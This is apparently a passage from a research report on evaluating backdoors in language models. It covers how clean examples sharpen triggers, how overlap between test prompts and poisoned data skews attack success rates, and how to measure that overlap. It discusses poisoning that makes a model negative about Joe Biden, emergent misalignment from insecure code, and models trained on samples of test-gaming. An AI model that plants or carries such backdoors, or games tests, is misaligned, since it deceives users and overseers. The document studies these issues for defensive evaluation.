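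Shared wording can act as a trigger even when the meaning is reversed. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." With that instruction, the models said they were Hitler nearly every time. They often did so with "Never adopt any unexpected characters" too, though the rates varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that shared wording is only part of the explanation, and that prompts are also more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activations similar to those from the original instruction.

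Most of the misaligned answers in these experiments were not copied from the training data. A model trained only on insecure code and harmless chat gave harmful answers on other topics, provided the format was right. So even if a backdoored model's answers are new, its behaviour may still depend on a format that the test prompts share with the poisoned data.

### How clean examples help the model find the trigger

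The clean examples in a model's training data also affect whether it ties a behaviour to the intended trigger or to the surrounding task. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this with backdoors in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and gave it ordinary requests, such as "Tell me a short story." It never answered in German, even when the user was Michael.

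Next, they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect, and neither did replacing the clean lists with general instruction data, so the clean examples had to share the task and format of the poisoned ones.

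Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let $t$ be how much of the behaviour the model attributes to the task and $g$ how much it attributes to the trigger. Every poisoned sample contains both the task and the trigger, so fitting the poisoned data requires only that

$$t+g=1$$

Many values of $t$ and $g$ satisfy this. Because the task makes up far more of each example than a name, training tends to link the behaviour to the task, and the name has little effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so they add the condition $t=0$. Then $g=1$, so the trigger alone produces the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues regard this as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain why large amounts of poisoned data sometimes taught the behaviour without any clean examples.

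Similar effects appeared with other behaviours. In one experiment, the poisoned samples showed a model gaming its tests under an inoculation prompt. A model trained only on these samples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when the training data also included clean examples of similar tasks, and 6.0% when the clean examples were maths problems instead.

This is consistent with the finding by Yan and colleagues that normal examples about Biden weakened the VPI backdoor. Unlike the clean lists in *Homeopathic Learning*, those examples contained the trigger, so they taught the model that a question about Biden can have an ordinary answer.

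The German result also shows a high success rate that topic leakage can't explain, since the test questions had nothing in common with lists of numbers and the training data contained no German to repeat. However, that result came from a fixed trigger. For topic triggers, it suggests that the same poison could make a model rely on a question template with one set of clean examples and on the topic itself with another. The experiments don't test this directly.

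### How the mix of prompts sets the headline rate

Recall, repeated claims and familiar formats would all raise the success rate on near prompts, which closely resemble some poisoned sample, relative to far prompts, which resemble none. The headline rate then depends on how many of each the test contains. If $w$ is the share of near prompts,

$$\text{measured rate}=w\times\text{near rate}+(1-w)\times\text{far rate}$$

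Suppose a hypothetical test has 200 prompts, 140 near and 60 far. The backdoor works on 60% of the near prompts and 20% of the far ones, so it succeeds on 84 + 12 = 96 prompts, a measured success rate of 48%. If only 10% of real users' prompts are near, the success rate in use is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%, half the measured rate.

The difference between the two figures is

$$(w_{\text{test}}-w_{\text{use}})\times(\text{near rate}-\text{far rate})=(0.7-0.1)\times(60\%-20\%)=24\text{ points}$$

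So overlap doesn't bias the estimate if the test has the same share of near prompts as real use, or if the backdoor works equally well on both kinds of prompt. We can't tell whether either is true from the overall success rate alone. Each row of the table describes a different backdoor that would score 48% on the same 200 prompts, allowing for rounding.

| Near rate | Far rate | Rate in the test (70% near) | Rate in use (10% near) |
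|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0% | 48% | 7% |
| 60% | 20% | 48% | 24% |
| 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 40% | 67% | 48% | 64% |

If a tester reports the near and far rates separately, readers can work out the rate for any mix of users, within the sampling error of 60 far prompts. But a gap between the two rates doesn't prove that the model is repeating its training data. The near prompts might be more open-ended, as in three of the datasets that Li and colleagues used, or the far prompts might give the model less opportunity to show the planted behaviour.

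### When a test understates a backdoor

A test with overlap can also underestimate how often the backdoor succeeds in use. If 90% of users' prompts are near in the example above, the backdoor succeeds 56% of the time in use, compared with 48% in the test. A tester who had removed every near prompt to avoid leakage would have reported 20%. That would be a fair measure of how well the backdoor works on unfamiliar subtopics, but far too low as an estimate of how often it succeeds for these users.

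The far rate can also be higher than the near rate, as in the last row of the table. This could happen if the near prompts are mostly factual questions, which leave little room for a negative answer. Askin and colleagues had an LLM rate, without seeing any answers, how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent misaligned answer. The prompts it rated higher tended to produce more misalignment after fine-tuning.

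A test can miss a backdoor if its prompts lack context that the behaviour depends on. Earlier researchers found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and got the same result on the standard questions. But when they added a note saying the answers were for a class, 7.1% were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone didn't cause the misalignment. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%.

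The result also depends on what the tester trains on. A tester who fine-tuned a model on only the 5,000 number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* would have seen no German and might have declared the lists harmless. The same lists produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time when they were mixed with enough clean lists.

Finally, a test can measure the wrong behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on insecure code, and the models scored an average of 0.00 on the eight standard misalignment questions. On a separate set of questions about discrimination, the rate of bad answers rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. A judge that scores only sentiment could likewise miss a backdoor that makes a model leave out a politician's achievements while keeping a neutral tone.

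## What overlap did to scores in other language tasks

Researchers have measured the effect of overlap more directly in other language tasks, by splitting the same data in two ways or by adding a known amount of overlap to the training data. The effect ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points, and overlap sometimes lowered scores.

### Authorship and the origin of "topic leakage"

The term "topic leakage" comes from research on identifying authors by their style. Because authors tend to keep writing about the same things, a model can identify them by topic instead. Researchers therefore train on some topics and test on others, relying on the dataset's topic labels to keep the two apart.

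*Topic-Regularized Authorship Representation Learning* (Sawatphol, Chaiwong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method that makes a model rely less on topic. As expected, the method slightly lowered scores on familiar topics, where topic is a useful clue. It should have raised scores on unfamiliar topics, and it did in four of six cases, but with one of the two base models it lowered scores on Reddit posts and fan fiction.

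Sawatphol and colleagues suspected that the supposedly unfamiliar test topics overlapped with the training topics, a problem they called "topic information leakage". For example, a random split can put stories labelled "Captain America" in the training set and "Doctor Strange" in the test set, although Thor and Tony Stark appear in both. Reddit's "literature" and "poetryreading" forums have a similar overlap. They picked these examples by hand and didn't measure how common such pairs were or how much the pairs changed the scores.

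Three of the four researchers took this further in their 2024 paper on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts share an author. Sawatphol and colleagues argue that some topics are more alike than others, but splitting data by topic label treats any two labels as equally different. A model that relies on topical words can then do well on supposedly unseen topics, and may outrank a model that has learned more about style.

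### Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling

Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), picks a set of topics that are as unlike one another as possible before anyone splits the data. It works as follows:

1. Convert every document into a vector, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Average the vectors within each topic.
2. Start the set with the topic that has the lowest average similarity to all the others.
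3. For each remaining topic $i$, compute its similarity to every topic already in the set. Call these values $S_i$, and give the topic a leakage score of
$$l_i=\operatorname{mean}(S_i)\times\max(S_i)$$
4. Add the topic with the lowest score, recompute the scores, and repeat until the set has $m$ topics. Discard the rest.

The leakage score includes the maximum to penalise a topic that closely matches one chosen topic but differs from the others. Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to the chosen topics, and another has 0.5 to all three. The first has a lower mean (0.4 against 0.5) but a higher leakage score (0.36 against 0.25), so HITS picks the second.

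Sawatphol and colleagues used HITS to choose 70 of the approximately 4,000 topics in a fan fiction collection, and drew five random sets of 70 for comparison. In the random sets, the most similar training and test topics included "X-Men: Evolution" with "X-Men: The Movie", and "Batman" with "DC Superheroes". The most similar pair in the HITS set was the television series "Girl Meets World" and "One Tree Hill".

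They tested five models on each set. One of them, the topic-fit model, relies on topic by design, because its input texts have the most common words hidden. Each score below is the average of four performance measures, each with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Random topics | HITS topics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 | −0.001 |
| Text compression (PPM) | 0.926 | 0.913 | −0.013 |
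| Topic-fit | 0.874 | 0.852 | −0.022 |
| Neural network (O2D2) | 0.671 | 0.648 | −0.023 |
| Neural network (LUAR) | 0.889 | 0.887 | −0.002 |

Only the drops for the compression and topic-fit models were statistically significant. Stricter topic separation lowered the score of the model built to exploit topics by about 2 points and barely changed the best model's score. The true effect of leakage could be larger, since HITS only reduced the average similarity between training and test topics from 0.84 to 0.78. It could also be smaller, because HITS changes the training topics too, which may account for some of the drop.

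Sawatphol and colleagues also expected HITS to make the ranking of the models more consistent across test splits. The average rank correlation between splits was 0.92 with HITS and 0.81 to 0.89 with the random sets, which averaged 0.86. With five models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the average improvement of 0.06 is equivalent to only about half a swap per comparison. When they varied the number of topics, HITS sets of 80 and 90 topics gave more stable rankings than a set of 60, even though the set of 60 had less topic overlap.

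The evidence that HITS exposes reliance on topic is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stabilises rankings. The researchers released both kinds of dataset as a benchmark called RAVEN. A much lower score on HITS topics than on random topics suggests that a model relies on topic.

### Near-identical items in standard datasets

Overlap can matter much more when many items come from the same source. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) examined five standard datasets, including AIMed. In AIMed, a model reads a sentence and decides whether two marked proteins interact. A sentence that names several proteins produces several items, which are identical except for the marked pair. AIMed has no official test set, and a random split can put versions of the same sentence in both the training and test sets.

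When Elangovan and colleagues instead kept all items from a document on the same side of the train-test split, the scores of three models fell by 13 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 77.9 to 64.4 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

For the other four datasets, they kept the original split and measured how many words each test item shared with its most similar training item, ignoring very common words. They then compared results for the quarters of the test set least and most similar to the training data.

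| Task | Measure | Least similar quarter | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gene names | F1 | 75.4 | 85.9 |
| Finding chemical names | F1 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| Detecting texts about protein interactions | F1 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| Detecting texts about protein interactions | Accuracy | 88.8 | 77.3 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | Accuracy | 92.8 | 92.9 |

Test items similar to the training data were clearly easier in the two tasks that involve finding names, but in the protein task accuracy was lower on similar items. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that this is because texts about interactions made up half of the training set but only 17% of the test set, and those in the test set were slightly more similar to the training data than the other test items. Similar and dissimilar items can therefore differ in ways unrelated to memorisation.

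For film reviews, similarity to the training data made no difference to scores. One reason may be that shared words are a poor guide to sentiment. The measure treats "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match, but a model that copied the answer from one to the other would be wrong. In the gene-name task, six of the few items most similar to the training data had exact copies there, and the model still did badly on them.

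Lewis and colleagues, cited by Elangovan and colleagues, found that 58% to 71% of test answers in three question-answering datasets also occurred in the training data, but only 28% to 34% of test questions were paraphrases of training questions. A filter that compares only prompts, like the one in VPI, would miss most of this answer overlap. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi found that the amount of overlap depends heavily on the dataset in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, which covers eleven classification and question-answering tasks.

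### Planting leakage in a search model's training data

Comparing similar and dissimilar items can't fully separate overlap from difficulty. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, came closer to separating them by adding the overlap themselves. They studied search models, which rank documents by relevance to a query. Developers often train these models on two collections with over 10 million queries, then test them on the 250 queries in Robust04. Fröbe and colleagues found that 69% of the Robust04 queries had near-duplicates in the training collections.

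For Robust04 and two smaller test sets, they built three kinds of training data:

- no leaked queries
- a fixed number of near-duplicates of test queries (500 for Robust04 and 100 for each of the others)
- the same number of actual test queries, as an upper limit on the effect

They added unrelated queries to bring the datasets to between 1,000 and 128,000 training examples, and trained five models on each. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks relevant documents nearer the top.

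Near-duplicates had no significant effect in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and test set. The three significant gains were all for KNRM, the weakest model on every test set. Two models got significantly worse on Robust04, with monoBERT falling from 0.394 to 0.373 and PACRR from 0.382 to 0.364. Fröbe and colleagues suggest this may be because the Robust04 articles are decades older than the web pages in the training data. Training on the test queries themselves raised the score in all 15 combinations, but only five gains were significant. The largest gain was again for KNRM, from 0.194 to 0.309 on Robust04.

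The benefit of leakage also shrank as the amount of unrelated data grew. Fröbe and colleagues call the overall results reassuring but recommend avoiding leakage in research, because small changes can reorder models with similar scores. On Robust04, for example, Duet scored higher than KNRM when neither was trained with near-duplicates, but KNRM moved ahead when it alone was trained with them.

### Benchmark contamination in LLMs

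For LLMs, the corresponding problem is benchmark contamination, in which training data contains test questions or versions of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including through blog posts and teaching materials that keep a problem's structure but change its wording.

Contamination can greatly raise test scores when the model sees the full answer. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment that added translation test items to the data for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. When these items included both the original sentence and its translation, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The effect was smaller in a 1-billion-parameter model, and there was no measurable effect for languages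 absent from the rest of the training data.

*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of 29 to 47 BLEU points, between test items whose translations also occurred in the training data and those whose translations did not. This is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because there were only 34 clean items and the contaminated ones were shorter. But a system that only looked up existing translations scored 81.8, so a high score on that test doesn't require any ability to translate.

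Reworded test questions can raise scores too. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples restate any given question from the MBPP programming benchmark. To simulate this rate with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were reworded versions of half the MuSR questions. On the other half of the questions, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on ordinary data alone. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary data got worse during training.

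For MBPP, the paper's detailed results differ from the summary in its introduction. Exact copies added 17 points on the questions the model trained on but only 2 on the others, so most of that gain was recall. Reworded copies added 9 points on the first group and 7 on the second.

Rewording doesn't always help, though. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, most reworded copies made little difference to accuracy, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that these copies differed too much from the real puzzles. The model had already seen about half of the ZebraLogic test set, which makes the result harder to interpret.

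Testers often look for contamination by rewording the test questions and checking whether scores fall. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cautions that models are sensitive to wording in general, and that rewording can raise or lower scores. A drop may therefore not be caused by memorised questions.

Developers still differ in how they search for overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for matching sequences of eight words or tokens and acknowledges that this won't find paraphrases or translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check that also compares meaning. That check removed 20,671 training examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

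### Applying the results to backdoors

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference. The finding that applies most directly is that test items counted as new can still closely resemble the training items. In VPI, one model wrote both the training and test prompts from the same request, which is a milder version of taking items from the same document. The drop of 13 to 14 points in AIMed shows that a shared source can greatly affect scores, but it isn't an estimate for VPI, whose prompts differ from one another much more than copies of one sentence do.

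A backdoor test measures how often a model shows the planted behaviour, not whether its answers are correct, so a complaint copied from the wrong poisoned sample can still count as a success. Overlap may therefore raise attack success rates more consistently than it raised search models' scores.

Overlap can still affect scores when few training samples are poisoned, as in VPI, where they made up only 1% of the data. Leaked queries mattered less to search models as the training data grew, but the unrelated queries trained the search models in the same skill as the leaked ones, whereas the other 99% of VPI's data hardly mentioned Joe Biden. Having few poisoned samples does limit how many subtopics they can cover, which leaves more new subtopics for test prompts.

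If a backdoor's trigger is a topic, its test set must include that topic. HITS could directly select new subject matter for a fixed trigger phrase, but for a backdoor about Biden it would have to work on subtopics, which somebody would first have to label. Even changing the name leaves some overlap. Hughes and colleagues trained models on triggers such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden". That full name never appeared in the training data, but both of its words appeared in the poisoned samples.

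## Measuring how close a test prompt is to the poison

To report separate success rates for near and far prompts, a tester first has to classify each prompt as near or far. The tester can compare wording or embeddings, sort prompts into subtopics, or ask a person or a language model to judge pairs of prompts. These methods can disagree even about simple cases.

Suppose the poison contains the prompt "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan", with an answer claiming that the plan would raise premiums. No other poisoned sample is about health care, and none is about space. Here are four invented test prompts:

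- **Near-duplicate:** "Analyze Joe Biden's new health care plan"
- **Paraphrase:** "How sound are Biden's proposals for medical coverage?"
- **New question on a covered subtopic:** "Did Biden's drug price rules help older patients?"
- **Uncovered subtopic:** "Analyze Joe Biden's space exploration plan"

### Shared word sequences

The simplest measures search the poisoned prompts for sequences of *n* consecutive words (n-grams) from the test prompt. The score is usually the share of these sequences that appear in the poison. With *n* = 2, the near-duplicate has six sequences, and four of them occur in the poisoned prompt, so it scores 0.67. Unlike ROUGE-L, this method doesn't allow gaps between matching words.

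In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared four such scores on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Two measure how much of a test item consists of matching sequences, a third can also allow small mismatches, and the fourth counts only the longest match. To see which scores detect overlap that affects results, they compared each model's result on the whole benchmark with its result on the items without overlap. The difference was significant for 54 combinations of model and benchmark with the longest-match score, and for 33 to 37 with each of the other scores.

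Scoring by the longest match prevents stock phrases scattered through a question from adding up to a high score. In a backdoor test, though, a stock phrase may be part of the trigger, so a tester should record shared templates separately instead of treating them as noise.

Singh and colleagues also found that searches for sequences longer than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) missed overlap that affected scores. But *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that a reasonable length depends on how long the test items are. The poisoned prompt about health care has six words, so a search for eight-word sequences would find no overlap with any of the four test prompts.

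The main weakness of all these scores is that they can miss paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried several detection methods on exam questions in algebra, sociology and US history, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. A search for shared ten-token sequences found none of the reworded pairs.

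### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text, like the ones HITS compares. Let $e(t)$ be the vector for a test prompt $t$, and $e(p_1),\dots,e(p_n)$ the vectors for the $n$ poisoned prompts. The similarity of $t$ to its nearest poisoned prompt is

$$s(t)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\frac{e(t)\cdot e(p_i)}{\lVert e(t)\rVert\,\lVert e(p_i)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing by their lengths can matter a great deal. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compares 500 phrases about people called John. Without the division, the values for similar phrases overlapped with those for identical ones, but cosine similarity separated them.

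Embeddings can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. In Yang and colleagues' test on reworded questions in algebra, sociology and US history, one embedding model had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.99 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Another did about as well on algebra and sociology but scored only 0.11 on US history.

No single similarity cut-off works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 suited algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. Topic backdoors probably have the same problem, because every prompt mentions the same person, so even unrelated questions will look similar.

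A baseline helps in interpreting similarity scores. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, takes models' attempts to reconstruct a question, compares them with a random other question from the same exam, and reports an average similarity of 0.21. For a Biden backdoor, the equivalent would be the average similarity between Biden prompts on different subtopics.

Two texts can also get a high similarity score when they are about different topics. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) gives an example of two arguments from different fields that score high because both are about necessity. Likewise, a question about whether a space programme was necessary might score high against one about whether a health care law was necessary.

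The nearest neighbour isn't always the most relevant one. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that restate competition programming problems, the most similar item was a true duplicate for only 28% of the problems. For 76%, at least one of the 100 most similar items was a duplicate. Several neighbours of each test prompt are therefore worth checking, not just the first.

### Subtopic labels and clusters

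A tester can also list subtopics and have a person or a language model assign each prompt to one. Alternatively, a clustering algorithm can group the prompts by their embeddings, and the tester then reads and names each group. Either method gives the number of poisoned samples, if any, that share a test prompt's subtopic, a count missing from the VPI experiment.

The result depends heavily on how broad the subtopics are. The poison covers the question about drug prices if "health care" is one subtopic, but not if "insurance" and "drug prices" are separate. Measured overlap can also be large or tiny depending on the unit compared. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports exact matches in a dataset where each item combines two sentences with a condition. About 27% of the test sentences also occur in the training data, but only 0.04% of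 the complete items do. A tester using subtopics should therefore report results for both a broad and a narrow set of labels.

Clusters have the same weaknesses as the embeddings used to form them. An algorithm may group prompts because they begin with "Analyze", even if their subjects differ, so someone needs to read the prompts in each group. Comparing the average embeddings of the subtopics, as HITS does for topics, can show which labels are too similar to count as different.

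### Judgement by a language model or a person

A judge reads a test prompt alongside a poisoned one and decides whether they are the same question, different questions on the same subtopic, or neither. With 200 test prompts and 520 poisoned samples, as in VPI, judging every pair would take 104,000 judgements. Yang and colleagues use embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test item, and show only those to a language model. With 20 candidates per prompt, the VPI data would need 4,000 judgements. However, this method misses any relevant sample that the embedding search ranks too low.

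Yang and colleagues' judge scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on reworded questions in all three subjects, but related questions are harder to detect than reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It detected at least 96% of problems that restated a training problem, but missed 17% to 30% of those that were only a part or special case of one. A new question on a covered subtopic resembles the second group, so a judge may be least reliable on the prompts that matter most in a backdoor test.

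Human annotators also disagree about overlap. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020), two annotators checked 100 trivia and search questions for paraphrases in the training data and agreed on 93% of them. Annotators would probably agree less often on whether two prompts share a subtopic, because the boundaries are less clear.

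### Where the measures disagree

The table compares the four test prompts with the poisoned prompt about health care. The word scores are exact, with "Biden's" counted as one word. The embedding values are invented for illustration. The last two columns give the answers a careful reader would probably choose.

| Test prompt | Shared two-word sequences | Embedding similarity (illustrative) | Subtopic covered? | Judgement |
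|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.67 | 0.97 | Yes | Same question |
| Paraphrase | 0.00 | 0.80 | Yes | Same question |
| Drug prices | 0.00 | 0.62 | Yes, if the label is "health care" | Same subtopic |
| Space exploration | 0.40 | 0.74 | No | Neither |

The space question has more word overlap with the poisoned prompt than the paraphrase does. The embedding values correctly place the paraphrase closer, but they still place the space question closer than the one about drug prices, because the space question shares a full name and a sentence pattern with the poisoned prompt.

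With a cut-off of 0.7, the tester would count the space question as near and the drug price question as far. A model that only repeats complaints about health care might then succeed on the "far" prompt and fail on the "near" one. The tester could mistake this repetition for steering.

But the space question is close to the poison if the model has learned to respond to the phrase "Analyze Joe Biden's". Shared wording is better for detecting reliance on a template, and subtopic labels are better for detecting repeated claims. Testers can check for either if they record both measures for every prompt.

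### Comparing the answers

A model can repeat a poisoned answer even when the test prompt is new. For example, it may respond to a question about drug prices with the poisoned claim about premiums. It may respond to the near-duplicate prompt by complaining that the plan neglects rural hospitals, a criticism that doesn't appear in the poison. The second answer is better evidence of steering, even though its prompt is much closer to the poison.

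Lewis and colleagues show how much this distinction can matter in ordinary question answering. They divided the test questions in a standard dataset into rewordings of training questions, new questions whose answers appear in the training data, and questions whose answers don't appear there. BART, a model that answers from memory, got 67.6%, 10.2% and 0.8% of these right, respectively. FID, which looks up documents first, got 71.3%, 48.3% and 34.5%. Part of the drop may be because the later groups are harder, since answers that don't appear in the training data tend to be rarer.

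Their method of finding paraphrases is also useful for studying backdoors. For each test question, they searched for training questions with similar answers, and annotators read up to 50 of these. A tester could likewise search the poisoned answers for a complaint that appears in the model's answer, whatever the prompts were about.

Automatic measures are less reliable for this than they are for prompts. One problem is that embeddings capture what a text is about better than which side it takes, so praise and criticism of the same health care plan could look like a match. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested embedding models on finding arguments for or against a claim. With the best of the three models, about 40% of the arguments retrieved from one dataset were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training reduced this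 to 2%, but on another dataset it raised the share of arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

Long texts are another problem because the embedding model in *From Small to Large* uses only the first 256 tokens. In the VPI example about gun violence, the complaint came after a list of Biden's proposals, so a limit like this could cut off the part that matters. *From Small to Large* also compares automatic scores with a language model's labels. A randomly chosen pair labelled a match scored higher than a randomly chosen non-match 79% to 88% of the time for exam answers, but only 59% to 76% of the time for reconstructed questions, where chance is 50%.

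A more direct method is to list the claims in the poisoned answers and have a judge compare each complaint in the model's answers with the list. The judge can mark each complaint as repeated, new, or too generic to tell (for example, "critics say he hasn't done enough"). A repeated claim isn't proof of copying, because complaints about premiums are common in public debate. To estimate how many matches occur by chance, the tester can openly ask the unpoisoned model for negative answers and compare them with the same list.

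### Success rates at graded distances

A tester can measure how the success rate changes with distance from the poison, instead of dividing test inputs into near and far. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (Yavuz and Gursoy, 2024) does this with classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. Yavuz and Gursoy trained the classifiers to label a review negative if it contained a phrase such as "He is a powerful actor". They then tested the phrase with an unseen adjective, "robust", and separately had a language model paraphrase the reviews containing the original phrase.

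The table shows the success rates for two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with 10% of the training data poisoned. IMDb contains full reviews, while SST contains single sentences.

| Classifier and dataset | Original phrase | Unseen adjective | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| BERT, SST | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| RoBERTa, SST | 100% | 70% | 7% |

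Yavuz and Gursoy also tried adjectives at increasing cosine distance (usually defined as 1 minus the similarity) from the original. For "strong", the replacements ranged from "stronger" at 0.19 to "magnetic" at 0.77. On IMDb, BERT labelled the reviews negative every time at all five distances, while RoBERTa's success rate fell as the distance grew.

They conclude that the models learned more than the trigger word. That seems right, but it isn't clear that the models learned a bias against strong male actors. All the unseen adjectives appeared in the same sentence, "He is a … actor". A model that responded to the rest of the sentence and ignored the adjective would also succeed at every distance. The much lower rates for paraphrased text fit this explanation, although paraphrasing may also have removed or changed the praise.

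The individual rates are noisy, too. Nearly all the rates for the original phrase and the unseen adjective are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that each comes from only about 33 reviews. On SST, RoBERTa's rate with the unseen adjective was 100% when 1% of the data was poisoned, 0% when 3% was, and 3% when 5% was.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues instead varied the distance between triggers within the poison. They trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers whose embeddings were close to it, further away, or further still. They then tested the models on parts of the triggers, and on "James Bond" with other words inserted in the middle. The table gives the results for a Llama model, which gave the wrong label about 20% of the time even without a trigger.

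| Test | "James Bond" only | With closest triggers | With middle group | With most distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James" alone | 43% | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| 20 tokens between "James" and "Bond" | 44% | 86% | 65% | 46% |

How broadly a backdoor works can depend on how the poisoned samples relate to one another and on how close the test input is to one of them. Similarity to the nearest sample can't show how the samples relate, so it would be useful to also report the average similarity to the ten nearest. The results are weaker evidence about unseen words, because other single words tested, such as "Jim", were parts of triggers the models had been trained on.

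Both studies concern the distance between triggers in classification tasks. They don't show how the success of a topic backdoor changes as test prompts move away from the poisoned subtopics.

### Choosing cut-offs before seeing the results

If a tester tries many cut-offs and reports the one with the largest gap between near and far prompts, a gap may appear by chance. Medical researchers have the same problem when they divide patients into high and low groups. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) criticises trying every possible cut-off and keeping the one with the lowest p-value. In a recent demonstration, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* applies this method to a gene's activity in brain tumours. The best cut-off in one group of patients gave a p-value of 0.004, which rose to 0.094 after correction for the search. In another group, the best cut-off suggested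 the opposite effect.

For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues used their results to choose the cut-off that gave the strongest statistical evidence of contamination. That was reasonable for finding out what kinds of overlap affect scores. But if a backdoor tester chose a cut-off this way and then cited the gap as evidence of repetition, the argument would be circular, because the cut-off would have been chosen to make that evidence strong.

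One solution is to sort the test prompts by similarity to the poison and divide them into groups of equal size before running the model. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, splitting at the median or another percentile chosen in advance introduces no bias. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, notes that many statisticians prefer three or more groups, which can reveal a nonlinear trend.

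But equal groups only show which test prompts are closer to the poison than others. If all the prompts came from one generator, even the most distant third may share subtopics with the poison. To set absolute cut-offs, people can label a sample of prompt pairs as the same question, the same subtopic or neither, and the tester can choose the values that best separate these labels. The pairs should come from the backdoor's own topic, and the tester should fix the cut-offs before seeing any of the model's answers.

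The similarity cut-off also has to match the claim. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) reports that none of its 110 test questions reached a similarity of 0.8 with any training question or video subtitle on any of four measures. This is good evidence against near-duplicates, but it doesn't show that the topics differ. Topical similarity was moderate on one of the measures, which the paper describes as expected given the shared source material.

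High overlap does not prove that a score is inflated. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), 34% of the test items also occur in the training data, but the best model's F1 score was only 0.1 points lower on the unseen items.

Testers can check how much overlap matters by repeating the main comparison under several definitions of overlap. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) does this for a program-writing benchmark in which 8.5% of the test items are exact copies of training items and 74.5% are variants. It estimates from four versions of the comparison that overlap inflated the measured effect by at most about 12 points, and may instead have reduced it by about 10.

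## Splits, controls and scoring that separate steering from repetition

Similarity measures can show that a test has few prompts far from the poisoned training data, but they can't add more. To separate steering from repetition, a tester has to plan the split between training and test data before writing any prompts, and train at least one more model for comparison.

### A test procedure

Suppose a backdoor makes a model negative about Joe Biden, and a tester wants to know how well it works on unfamiliar subtopics. Each step below rules out a different explanation for a high success rate.

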